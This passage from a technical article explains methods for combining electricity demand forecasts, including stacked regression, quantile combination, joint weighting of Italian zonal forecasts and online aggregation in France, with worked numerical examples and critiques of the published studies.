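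Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, made this case in reply to Granger and Ramanathan, and found that restricting the weights slightly improved forecasts of American national output. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that estimates of the error covariances can be quite unstable without a large data set, particularly when the forecasts are highly correlated. Weiss and colleagues report that least squares with non-negative weights summing to one often does better in practice than unrestricted least squares, although it is inferior in theory.

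Free weights without an intercept have another drawback. Write $e_{i,t} = f_{i,t} - y_t$ for the error of forecast $i$. The combined error is then

$$\hat{y}_t - y_t = \Big(\sum_i w_i - 1\Big) y_t + \sum_i w_i e_{i,t}.$$

If the weights sum to 0.97, the first term is -30 MW when the load is 1,000 MW and -18 MW when it is 600 MW. The combined forecast's error therefore follows the daily load curve, even if the base forecasts' errors are random from hour to hour. An intercept of 24 MW would remove the average error but leave the forecast 6 MW too low at the peak and 6 MW too high at night. This smaller daily swing is an improvement only if the base forecasts exaggerate the swing. For unbiased load forecasts, making the weights sum to one is safer. An intercept is better reserved for a lasting bias like the one in the factory example.

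Besides the advantage Breiman gave, non-negative weights have a practical one. The regression often sets several of them to exactly zero, so the forecaster can stop running those models. But a negative weight is sometimes correct, as it was for the weaker of two highly correlated forecasts, and the restriction then makes the combined forecast less accurate.

A ridge penalty is a gentler restriction. It discourages large weights by adding $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$ to the sum of squared errors, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two base forecasts are identical. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give the same combined forecast as weights of 3 and -2, so least squares alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. The squared weights sum to 0.5 in the first case and 13 in the second, so even a tiny penalty favours the equal weights. If the weights must also sum to one, the penalty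 pulls them towards a plain average. In the example with the four evenings, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 raises the lookup model's weight from 0.14 to 0.25, and a very large $\lambda$ would raise it to 0.5. A forecaster would normally choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on later data.

### Separate weights and nonlinear second stages

Using one set of weights for the whole day is a compromise, because a forecast's accuracy can vary by hour. On the invented Monday from the first example, daily persistence missed the 04:00 load by 20 MW and the 08:00 load by 210 MW, so it should get more weight at night than in the morning. Fitting separate weights for each hour allows this, but leaves much less data for each fit. Four weeks of data contain 672 hourly rows but only 28 for any single hour, four of which are Mondays.

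Dudek's "local" training is another way to let the weights vary. It fits the second stage only to the past hours in the table whose base forecasts most resemble the current ones. He tried using between 20 and 300 such hours. The lower end of that range looks risky for a linear second stage, which has to estimate 17 coefficients, one for each of the 16 base forecasts plus an intercept.

The second stage can also be nonlinear. *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning* (Dudek, 2025) compares linear regression with two kinds of neural network, a random forest (the average of many decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour method. All of them take the base forecasts as inputs. A nonlinear model could learn, for example, that one forecast is reliable only when the load is low.

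The forest and the nearest-neighbour method output a weighted average of past loads, not of the base forecasts. Unlike a linear combination, they therefore cannot forecast more than the highest load in their training data, even if every base model forecasts a record peak.

Wolpert expected sophisticated second stages to beat simple ones, but he also showed how they can do harm. For example, a base model might be right 70% of the time, with only one other possible answer whenever it is wrong. A second stage with one past example of a given prediction will repeat the prediction if it was right that time and switch to the alternative if it was wrong. It repeats the prediction 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and it switches 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those, so its overall accuracy is only 58%. With 25 past examples, most of them would wrongly favor switching only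 about 2% of the time. Wolpert advised using a smooth second stage that draws on many examples at once, a description that fits linear regression fairly well.

### A second method with the same name

*Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) also calls its method stacked regression and cites Breiman for the term. Its regression treats tomorrow's load as the unknown, whereas Breiman's takes the load as known and solves for the weights. "Stacked" here means that all the base forecasts are placed in one long column. The paper develops the theory for many related series at once, but the theory for a single series takes only a few lines.

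Assume that each base forecast is the true load plus an error that averages zero. In a column, this is

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{1}y + \mathbf{e},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the forecasts, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $y$ is the unknown load and $\mathbf{e}$ holds the errors, with covariance table $\Sigma$. Ordinary least squares would choose the $y$ with the smallest sum of squared distances from the forecasts, which is their plain average. Generalized least squares takes account of the fact that some errors are larger than others and that they move together. It minimises

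$$Q(y) = (\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{1}y)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{1}y).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $-2\,\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{1}y) = 0$, and therefore

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}} = \mathbf{w}'\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

These are Newbold and Granger's minimum-variance weights. They sum to one without anyone requiring it, and the combined error has a variance of $1/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$.

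When the lookup and straight-line models forecast the four evenings using only earlier data, their mean squared errors were 950 and 175, and the mean product of their errors was 25. With these numbers in $\Sigma$, the two entries of $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ are in the ratio 150 to 925, so the weights are 0.14 and 0.86. The regression with weights summing to one gave the same weights because it minimises the same combined squared error. If the lookup model forecasts 1,050 MW for the fifth evening and the line forecasts 1,000 MW, the combined forecast is 1,007 MW with either method.

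For one series, then, the choice between the two methods is mostly about convenience. In the ordinary regression, it is easy to add an intercept or require the weights to be non-negative. In the generalized version, it is easy to simplify $\Sigma$, for instance by setting the correlations to zero, which gives the inverse-variance weights. The generalized version also extends to several series whose forecasts have to add up, such as demand in a country and in each of its regions, but it assumes the base forecasts are unbiased.

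### From one number to a range

An operator deciding how much reserve to hold needs to know how high the load might go, as well as its most likely value. The $\alpha$-quantile of tomorrow's load is the level that the load has a probability $\alpha$ of not exceeding, so there is a 90% chance that the load will be at or below the 0.9-quantile. Stacking can produce quantiles from base forecasts that are single numbers. The main change is to replace the squared error with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For an actual load $y$ and a forecast quantile $q$, it is

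$$L_\alpha(y,q) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\alpha)(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the load turns out to be 1,000 MW. A forecast of 980 MW has a loss of 18, while a forecast of 1,020 MW has a loss of 2. Raising the forecast by 1 MW reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the load is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 each time the load is below it. These changes balance on average when the load is below the forecast 90% of the time, so the forecast with the lowest average loss is the 0.9-quantile.

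Dudek describes three ways to use this idea in a second stage, and produces 99 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99. The most direct is quantile linear regression. It has the same form as Granger and Ramanathan's regression with an intercept, but it minimises the quantile loss and fits a separate intercept and weights for each quantile. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, so the result is the least absolute deviation regression that Weiss and colleagues suggest for base forecasts that occasionally have very large errors.

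Separate weights for each quantile let the width of the range depend on the base forecasts. Suppose the 0.95-quantile is $0.3f_1 + 0.7f_2 + 40$ and the 0.05-quantile is $0.7f_1 + 0.3f_2 - 40$. The range is 80 MW wide when the forecasts agree and 100 MW wide when $f_2$ is 50 MW higher than $f_1$. It narrows when $f_2$ is lower than $f_1$, and if the gap is more than 200 MW, the upper quantile falls below the lower one. Forecasters who fit each quantile separately have to check for such crossings, and can fix them by sorting the quantiles.

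Another method starts with an ordinary combined forecast, which Dudek gets from a random forest. He adds the forest's past errors to the new forecast, fits a smooth distribution to the results and reads off the quantiles. This assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Dudek calculates the past errors on the forest's own training data, where they are likely to be too small for the same reason that the lookup model's were zero. The range may therefore be too narrow, and errors from held-back data would be safer.

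The last method, a quantile regression forest, keeps all the past loads in each tree's final groups instead of only their average. For a new set of base forecasts, it weights each past load by how often that load falls in the same group as the new forecasts. If five loads of 940, 960, 980, 1,000 and 1,060 MW each have a weight of 0.2, the 0.8-quantile is 1,000 MW. All the quantiles come from the same weighted list, so they cannot cross, but none can exceed the largest load in the list, 1,060 MW. The highest quantiles are therefore least dependable in record-breaking weather, when an operator would most want to use them.

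## What happened when Italy's official load forecast was combined with yesterday's load?

Terna's load forecast takes account of the weather, climate trends and socio-economic conditions. Daily persistence uses only yesterday's measurements, and its MAE for Italy as a whole in 2024 was almost five times Terna's. But when Girolimetto and Di Fonzo combined the two, weighting the forecasts for all the bidding zones together, the MAE of the national forecast fell by about 7%. They called this a "free lunch" because both base forecasts come from Terna's public data and the calculation is trivial.

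### The experiment

The study covers eight series of 15-minute loads: the national total and the zones North, Centre-North, Centre-South, South, Calabria, Sicily and Sardinia. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recalculated the weights for each of the 366 days of 2024. The forecast for 1 January, for example, used errors from the previous four weeks, 4 to 31 December 2023.

They tried several ways of setting the weights. The table shows the MAE relative to that of Terna's own forecast, for Italy as a whole and three of its zones.

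| Forecast | Italy | North | Sicily | Sardinia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily persistence | 4.67 | 5.78 | 3.12 | 2.23 |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 3.07 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| Separate weights for each series | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| Separate weights, then adjusted to add up | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| Joint weights for all zones | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

A plain average was much less accurate than the official forecast alone. The separate weights in the table are inversely proportional to each forecast's mean squared error, so they give persistence very little influence. They did not change the accuracy of the national forecast, but they helped a little in Sicily and Sardinia, where persistence was least bad. Weights that also accounted for the error correlation gave nearly the same results. The joint weights improved the forecast in every zone, from 5.95% in Centre-South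 to 7.17% in the North.

The combination reduced national mean squared error by 12.74%, which is larger than 7.1% mostly because the errors are squared. The square root gives a 6.6% reduction in RMSE, so the combination reduced large errors by about as much as ordinary ones.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also ran a Diebold-Mariano test for each time of day. This test checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' losses is larger than chance would explain. The joint combination was significantly more accurate than Terna's national forecast at 72% of the 96 times, and Terna's was significantly more accurate at 4%. The paper's statement that the improvements are significant "across all horizons" is therefore too strong. The 96 tests are not independent, because neighbouring quarter-hours have similar errors, but 72% is still far more than the roughly 5% that chance would produce on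 average.

The separate weights beat Terna's forecast significantly at 42% of the times and lost to it significantly at 36%, so their average of 1.000 reflects real gains and losses that offset each other. After the forecasts were adjusted to add up, they won at 66% of the times and lost at 2%, even though the average gain was only 2%. A high percentage in these tests shows that an improvement is consistent, but is little guide to its size.

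### Why the zone forecasts must add up

Italy's load is the sum of the loads in its zones, so if the zone forecasts don't add up to the national forecast, at least one of them must be wrong. Forecasts that do add up are called coherent. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024) point out that incoherent forecasts cannot be used directly for decisions that depend on the totals matching, such as allocating resources.

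Combining each series separately usually destroys coherence, meaning that the zonal forecasts no longer add up to the national one. Suppose a country has two zones. The operator forecasts 600 MW for the first, 400 MW for the second and 1,000 MW nationally, while persistence gives 500, 380 and 880 MW. Both sets are coherent. If persistence gets a weight of 0.05 in the first zone, 0.15 in the second and 0.04 nationally, the combined forecasts are 595, 397 and 995 MW. The zones now sum to 992 MW, 3 MW less than the national forecast.

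Using the same weight everywhere would prevent this, but persistence should get more weight in Sardinia than in the North. A common alternative is to reconcile the forecasts afterwards, adjusting them all so that they add up and changing the least reliable ones most. In the Terna study, this step alone accounts for the improvement from 1.000 to 0.980. The joint method is a simpler way to make the forecasts add up. It combines the zone forecasts and uses their sum as the national forecast.

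### How the joint weights work

Two base forecasts for each of seven zones make 14 forecasts. Their error covariance matrix contains 14 variances and 91 different covariances, which is a lot to estimate from four weeks of data. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo simplify the matrix in two ways. They shrink it by multiplying every covariance by the same factor between 0 and 1, leaving the variances unchanged. For example, a factor of 0.8 turns an error correlation of 0.9 into 0.72. They also set some of the covariances to zero.

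It is not entirely clear which covariances the Terna study sets to zero. It describes them as those "between different variables and different experts", where a variable is a zone's load and an expert is a source of forecasts. They cannot be all the covariances, because the joint weights would then be the same as the separate ones, and the results in the table are different. The 2024 paper recommends setting every covariance between different forecasters to zero and keeping the covariances between zones within each forecaster's errors. Read literally, the Terna study's wording might also keep the covariance between Terna's error and persistence's error in the same zone. Both readings keep the covariances between zones, which distinguish the method from separate weighting.

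Under the 2024 recommendation the formula is fairly simple. Let $\mathbf{t}$ hold Terna's seven zone forecasts and $\mathbf{p}$ the seven from persistence, with error covariance matrices $W_T$ and $W_P$. The generalized least squares method for a single series extends to all seven loads $\mathbf{y}$ by minimising

$$Q(\mathbf{y}) = (\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{y})'W_T^{-1}(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{y}) + (\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y})'W_P^{-1}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y}).$$

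Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{t} + W_T\,(W_T + W_P)^{-1}(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{t}).$$

The combined forecast adds a correction to Terna's forecast. Each zone's correction depends on the gaps between the persistence and Terna forecasts in all seven zones, so a gap in Calabria can change the forecast for Sicily. Without covariances between zones, each zone's correction would depend only on its own gap.

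### How such a poor forecast can help

In an invented country with two zones, A and B, the operator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 60 MW in A and 20 MW in B. Persistence has an error that both zones share, with a standard deviation of 150 MW, because weather and the day of the week affect them alike, plus an independent error of 60 MW in each zone. Nationally, persistence's RMSE is 312 MW and the operator's is 63 MW, a ratio of 4.9. Combining the two national forecasts gives persistence a weight of 0.04 and reduces the operator's RMSE by only 2%, compared with 14% for the joint method.

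To see why, suppose the operator forecasts 1,000 MW for each zone, while persistence gives 890 MW for A and 800 MW for B.

| | Gap between persistence and operator (MW) | Joint correction (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Zone A | -110 | +20 |
| Zone B | -200 | -5 |
| Country | -310 | +15 |

The operator is rarely far wrong in B, so the 200 MW gap there probably means that demand was generally low yesterday. Persistence should then be about 200 MW too low in A as well. But persistence is only 110 MW below the operator's forecast in A, which suggests that the operator's forecast is also too low there. The joint method raises the forecast for A by 20 MW and the national forecast by 15 MW. A single national weight would instead lower the national forecast by 12 MW, because the total gap is negative.

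Repeating yesterday's load predicts the overall level of demand poorly but predicts the differences between zones much better. Something similar is probably true in Italy, although Girolimetto and Di Fonzo do not report the weights that would confirm it.

There is another way to look at the gap. For any quarter-hour of day $d$, persistence is yesterday's load $y_{d-1}$, so

$$y_{d-1} - t_d = (y_{d-1} - t_{d-1}) - (t_d - t_{d-1}).$$

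The first bracket is how far yesterday's load was above Terna's forecast for yesterday. The second is the change Terna predicts from yesterday to today. Suppose Terna forecast 30,000 MW for a Sunday evening, the load was 30,500 MW, and Terna's forecast for Monday evening is 38,000 MW. The gap is then 500 - 8,000 = -7,500 MW. Terna's 500 MW error on Sunday is potentially useful information, but it is much smaller than the predicted rise of 8,000 MW.

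Demand rises on Monday in every zone, so comparing the zones removes much of the predicted change and leaves more of yesterday's errors. If Terna's errors tend to persist from one day to the next, the joint method may work largely by correcting them indirectly, although anyone with the same data could calculate yesterday's errors directly.

### How much of the gain comes from newer data?

The combination uses all of yesterday's load, which Terna may not have had when it made its forecast. Italy's day-ahead market closes at noon on the day before delivery, according to *Technical Rule no. 03 rev. 14 MPE* (2026), the timetable of GME, which runs the exchange. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires the day-ahead forecast by 10:00, two hours before the market closes. A forecast made by then cannot use the last 14 hours of that day's load, which supply 56 of the 96 values in daily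 persistence. Austria's operator, APG, publishes even earlier, at 08:00.

However, the regulation also requires an update when conditions change significantly. According to *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (Incremona and De Nicolao, 2021), Terna publishes its whole-day forecast between 00:00 and 00:15 on the day itself. That would leave time to include all of yesterday's load, but the publication time does not show when Terna ran its model or which measurements it used.

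A supplier who calculates the combination just after midnight has missed the day-ahead auction by twelve hours. It could still help with trading during the day, since GME's timetable allows trades up to half an hour before delivery. For that purpose, the combination should be compared with the best forecast Terna could make at midnight.

Incremona and De Nicolao provide the best evidence on what newer data are worth. They forecast national load using only past load up to midnight, with no weather data at all. Their models start with the load at the same time a week ago and adjust it according to how yesterday differed from the same weekday a week earlier. They tested the models on 2017, 2018 and 2019, training each time on the year before. These are the MAEs in gigawatts (GW) for Terna, one of their better models, and the plain average of the two:

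| Year | Terna | Load-only model | Average | Gain of the average over the load-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 17% |
| 2018 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 12% |
| 2019 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 8% |

The load-only model had a lower MAE than Terna's forecast in every year, though its RMSE was slightly higher in 2017. Recent measurements are a likely reason it could do this without weather data. Incremona and De Nicolao found that the largest fitted weights were on yesterday's load at the same time of day and on the last readings before midnight.

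Averaging then improved further on a model that already used the newest data, so newer data cannot explain all of the gain. Terna's forecast contains weather information that the load-only model lacks, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.26 to 0.31. These tests were easier than the 2024 one because Incremona and De Nicolao left out 66 days a year around holidays, and also the days exactly a week after them.

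The paper also tests a much simpler model, which adjusts last week's load using only yesterday's change at the same time of day. If yesterday's 19:00 load was 4% higher than a week earlier and the fitted coefficient is 0.7, the model raises last week's 19:00 load by about 2.8%. On its own, the model was 19% worse than Terna's forecast in 2017 and about equal to it in 2018 and 2019. Averaging the two forecasts gave an MAE 7% lower than Terna's in 2017 and 20% lower in each of the next two years. These results cover different years and a different selection of days from the joint method's, so they don't prove that this average would beat the joint method in 2024. They suggest that a better free forecast may help more than a more sophisticated way of weighting daily persistence.

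Terna's forecasts were also too high on average, by 0.52 GW in 2018 and 0.65 GW in 2019 in Incremona and De Nicolao's data. The square of that bias made up 21% of Terna's mean squared error in 2018 and 30% in 2019. Subtracting the average error of the previous few weeks might have removed much of the bias. Terna may have fixed the problem by 2024, but it would be worth checking because the joint method assumes unbiased forecasts.

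### The missing comparison

The obvious rival to the combination is Terna's forecast corrected with its own latest errors. For each zone and time of day, it would be

$$\hat{y}_d = t_d + a + b\,(y_{d-1} - t_{d-1}),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the same four weeks of data. The intercept $a$ removes a lasting bias, and $b$ carries over part of yesterday's error. This is the same idea as the correction that reduced the squared error of the combined airline forecasts by 31%. It uses the same measurements as the Terna study but no persistence forecast.

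If the corrected forecast also had an MAE 7% below Terna's, combining would be unnecessary. If the improvement were smaller, the next step would be to replace Terna's original forecast with the corrected one in the joint combination, and any further improvement would then come from combining. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo tested neither the corrected forecast nor this combination. I suspect error correction explains a good part of the 7%, since the difference between the persistence forecast and Terna's includes yesterday's error.

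A second check would be to withhold the newest data by using the load from 48 hours earlier as the persistence forecast for times after 10:00. Terna certainly had that data when its day-ahead forecast was due. If the gain from combining disappeared, it must have depended on the newer measurements.

Springer published Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's study in June 2025 in the conference volume *Statistics for Innovation III*. The University of Padua's record of it lists no citations, and there is no sign of an independent replication. A related study, *Forecasting Italian daily electricity generation disaggregated by geographical zones and energy sources* (2025), uses joint combination to forecast 76 daily series of Italian power generation up to seven days ahead. It does not cover load, so it cannot test the result for Terna's load forecast. A replication would take little effort, because Terna's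 portal has both the forecasts and the measured loads back to 2020.

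## How much does combining improve electricity demand forecasts?

Combining also helped in most of the studies outside Italy. The best combination usually had an error 2% to 20% lower than the best base forecast. Learned weights beat a plain average by a similar margin in some studies and by almost nothing in others. They helped most when some base forecasts were much better than the rest, or when demand changed suddenly.

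### Sixteen models in 35 countries

Dudek ran the widest test, using 16 base models and 100 test hours for each of 35 European countries, or 3,500 hours in all. The main measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the errors when each is taken as a percentage of the actual load.

| Forecast | MAPE (%) | Mean squared error (thousand MW²) |
|---|---|---|
| Best base model | 1.70 | 224 |
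| Plain average | 1.91 | 317 |
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.82 | 287 |
| Linear regression | 1.63 | 213 |
| Simple neural network | 1.59 | 181 |
| Recurrent neural network | 1.55 | 140 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.54 | 179 |
| Random forest | 1.52 | 174 |

The plain average beat 15 of the 16 base models, but its MAPE was 12% higher than that of the best one, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Combining the models with linear regression gave a MAPE 4% lower than the best model's. Combining them with a random forest gave a MAPE 11% lower than the best model's and 20% lower than the plain average's.

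In the second stage, both linear regression and the random forest were most accurate when trained on all the earlier hours of 2018 rather than only on similar ones, although the random forest lost little accuracy with less data. The best simple neural network had a single hidden unit, which suggests that the relationship between the base forecasts and the load was close to linear.

A hundred hours are too few to tell the methods apart within one country. The forest was significantly more accurate than another method in 33 of 245 country-level comparisons and significantly less accurate in none.

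The 11% gain probably overstates the benefit of combining, because the second stage had more recent loads than the base models. The recurrent network's forecast was outside the range of all 16 base forecasts in 447 cases, and in 192 of them the actual load was outside the range on the same side. Knowing the latest errors would make it much easier to go outside the range in the right direction. A fairer test would withhold the last day of loads from the second stage.

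Dudek also chose the best settings from results on the test hours and describes no separate validation period. Nearest neighbours had 39 possible combinations of settings, but its accuracy hardly changed between them, so the resulting bias is probably small. The lack of any comparison with daily or weekly persistence is a bigger problem, because without one readers can't calculate MAE relative to a simple baseline.

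In Dudek's experiments with ranges, a 90% range built from a random forest's errors on its own training data contained the actual load only 59% of the time. The ranges from quantile linear regression and the quantile regression forest contained it 90% and 91% of the time. The quantile regression forest's average quantile loss was 2% lower than the linear regression's, but the difference was significant in only one country. Although both methods' ranges had close to the intended coverage, their medians had a MAPE of 1.75%, slightly worse than the best base model's.

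### Three weather forecasts in one load model

A forecaster with only one load model can still combine forecasts by running it with different weather data. De Vilmarest and colleagues did this for French national demand, using one forecast from Météo-France and two from the European weather centre ECMWF. Their load model adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs, and adjusts the size of each curve as new loads arrive. These are the RMSEs for forecasts made 24 hours ahead:

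| Forecast | 2023 (MW) | 2024 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF, HRES | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF, EPS | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Plain average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights | 1,085 | 961 |
| Weights updated over time | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

The fixed weights were based on data from 2021 and 2022, with a separate set for each horizon. Météo-France received more weight at short horizons, where its weather forecasts led to much better load forecasts. The temperature-dependent weights were higher for Météo-France in hot weather and for ECMWF in cold weather.

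In 2024 none of this improved on the plain average, whose RMSE was 4.3% lower than the best single provider's. In 2023 the plain average lowered RMSE by 1.3% and the temperature-dependent weights lowered it by 2.7%. The paper concludes that a plain average accounts for most of the gain, which is right for 2024, but in 2023 it accounted for only about half.

The gains are small because the three load forecasts share a model and differ only in their weather data. Their RMSEs imply an average error correlation of about 0.84 in 2023 and 0.81 in 2024, so the three together were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent forecasts.

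Combining helped more at the extremes, where it reduced the quantile loss by 13% at the 1% level and 9% at the 99% level. A more flexible version, which let the width of the range vary with the weather and calendar, reduced it by 18% and 11%. Adding the disagreement between the three load forecasts as an input increased these reductions to 21% and 17%. When the providers disagree, tomorrow's weather is probably hard to predict, so the range should be wider.

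### Near-identical models

Tao Hong and co-workers call predictions from nearly identical regression models "sister forecasts". For example, one model might use two years of training data and another three, or the models might treat recent temperatures differently. Sister forecasts are easy to produce, but their errors are usually highly correlated. Averaging eight equally accurate sister forecasts reduces the RMSE by only 2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.95, and by 9% if it is 0.8.

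*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combined 24 forecasts of national demand from the French electricity company EDF, covering September 2007 to August 2008. Fifteen came from versions of one nonlinear regression with different temperature effects and short-term corrections, eight came from versions of an additive model, and the last was based on similar days in the past. The plain average of the 24 forecasts had an RMSE of 0.724 gigawatts (GW), compared with 0.782 GW for the best single forecast.

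That 7% gain is approximate because each forecast was scored only on the hours it predicted, and some forecasts were available only in winter or were missing around public holidays. The test also left out the public holidays themselves and the Christmas period.

The nonlinear regression produced 15 of the 24 sister forecasts, so it had most of the weight in their plain average. Giving each of the three model types a third of the weight raised the RMSE to about 0.736 GW, perhaps because this gave too much weight to the single similar-days forecast.

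### Updating the weights after every outcome

Stacked regression fits its weights to a table of past forecasts. Online aggregation instead keeps a running score for each base forecast, which this literature calls an "expert", and adjusts the weights whenever a new load becomes known. The simplest version works like this:

1. Give every base forecast the same weight.
2. Combine the forecasts with the current weights.
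3. When the load is known, add each forecast's error to its running total.
4. Recalculate the weights from the totals, and return to step 2.

If $S_{j,t}$ is the total error of forecast $j$ up to time $t$, its next weight is

$$w_{j,t+1} = \frac{e^{-\eta S_{j,t}}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta S_{k,t}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A higher rate moves weight away from inaccurate forecasts more quickly. Suppose demand in an invented region falls suddenly on the second day. Forecast A comes from a model that does not adapt, while forecast B follows recent loads. With absolute errors and $\eta = 0.05$, three days would go as follows, with loads in MW:

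| Day | Forecast A | Forecast B | Weight on A | Combined forecast | Actual load | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 960 | 0.50 | 980 | 990 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.73 | 987 | 900 | 87 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 910 | 0.18 | 926 | 900 | 26 |

After the first day the totals are 10 for A and 30 for B, so A's weight rises to $e^{-0.5}/(e^{-0.5}+e^{-1.5}) = 0.73$. A therefore has the larger weight on the second day, when its forecast is 100 MW too high. The totals are then 110 and 80, and A's weight drops to 0.18. After the third day the totals are 210 and 90, and A's weight is only 0.002.

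Regret is the combination's total error minus the total error of a benchmark chosen with hindsight. The combination's total error is 123 MW and that of B, the best single forecast, is 90 MW, so the regret relative to B is 33 MW. A plain average would have had a total error of 140 MW and a regret of 50 MW.

A regret bound limits how large this number can become. For $N$ forecasts whose errors are never larger than $L$, over $T$ periods, Devaine and colleagues prove a result that gives

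$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ reduces the right-hand side to $L\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. With two forecasts and errors of at most 100 MW, the regret over a year of daily forecasts cannot exceed 1,125 MW, or an average of 3.1 MW a day. This bound grows with the square root of the number of days, so the limit on the daily average falls to about 1 MW after ten years.

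The bound holds for any sequence of loads, including one with a lockdown in it, so the errors need not be random, unbiased or similar from one month to the next. But it only compares the combination with its own members, so if they are all poor, the combination can be poor too. The bound also allows very bad days, such as the second day in the example.

The learning rate with the best guarantee may also work badly in practice. In the one-year example it would be 0.0012, which would still give A a weight of 0.46 after the third day. Devaine and colleagues found that the theoretical rates performed poorly on their data, and that for France, combining forecasts with these rates was practically equivalent to taking a plain average. Each day, they instead used the rate that would have worked best up to then.

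Two changes to the method made more difference. The "gradient" version scores each forecast by whether giving it more weight would have reduced the combined error, rather than by the forecast's own error. On the second day of the example, the combination was too high, so a third forecast of 780 MW would have gained the most weight because it was the lowest, even though its error of 120 MW would have been the largest. The regret bound for this version compares the combination with the best fixed set of non-negative weights that sum to one, which is a harder benchmark than the best single forecast.

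The other change, called fixed share, spreads a small part of the total weight equally over all the forecasts after each update. Sharing 5% would raise A's weight from 0.002 to about 0.03 after the third day. Its weight could then recover much faster if demand returned to normal.

Devaine and colleagues tested these methods on the French data and on 35 forecasts of Slovak demand between 11:00 and 12:00, covering 1,095 days. These are the RMSEs:

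| Method | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Plain average | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Online, scored by own error | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Online, gradient version | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Online, gradient version with fixed share | 28.5 | 0.623 |

Scoring each forecast by its own error did not improve on the plain average in France. The gradient version with fixed share reduced the RMSE by 14% there and by 8% in Slovakia. Because the best weights changed over time, it even beat the best fixed weights, which could only be known in hindsight. It also made large errors smaller.

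EDF needed forecasts at noon for the next 24 hours, so the weights could change only once a day. From noon to 21:00, the fixed-share method was clearly better than the best fixed weights, but it was slightly worse between 06:00 and noon the next day.

### A forecast that treated every day as Saturday

France's COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020 severely tested demand forecasts, because models trained on earlier years kept predicting the demand of normal working days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) combined an additive model like EDF's with several adaptive versions of it. Some used a Kalman filter, which revises a model's coefficients after each observation. Another used the changes in demand already seen in Italy, where the lockdown had started a week earlier.

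They also noticed that daily demand curves had started to look like Saturday curves, so they added a forecast from the ordinary model with every day labelled as a Saturday. The table gives the RMSEs in MW.

| Forecast | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additive model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Best single model in each period | 979 | 1,902 | 854 |
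| "Every day is Saturday" | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Online combination without Saturday | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Online combination with Saturday | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The Saturday forecast was the least accurate in the first month, yet adding it reduced the combination's RMSE by 19%. The other models' forecasts were mostly too high and the Saturday forecast was too low, so their errors offset each other. Without the Saturday forecast, the combination was less accurate than its best member. In Italy, daily persistence was similarly poor on its own but useful in combination.

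By the second period, the adaptive models had enough data on the new pattern to adjust to it, and including the Saturday forecast made the combination slightly less accurate. Before the lockdown, combining was also slightly less accurate than using the best single model.

The algorithm needed human help to account for the lockdown. Obst and colleagues chose which forecasts to add, and gave each one a starting weight of one twelfth when the lockdown began. The Italian adjustment helped most in the first two days, when its RMSE was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the ordinary model. All the forecasts used observed temperatures, so real day-ahead errors would have been larger.

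French researchers have since used online aggregation for other difficult cases. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) combined four versions of an additive model during the 2022 energy crisis. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) built models for only some local substations and combined them to forecast the others, which avoids maintaining a model for every substation.

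### What competition winners did

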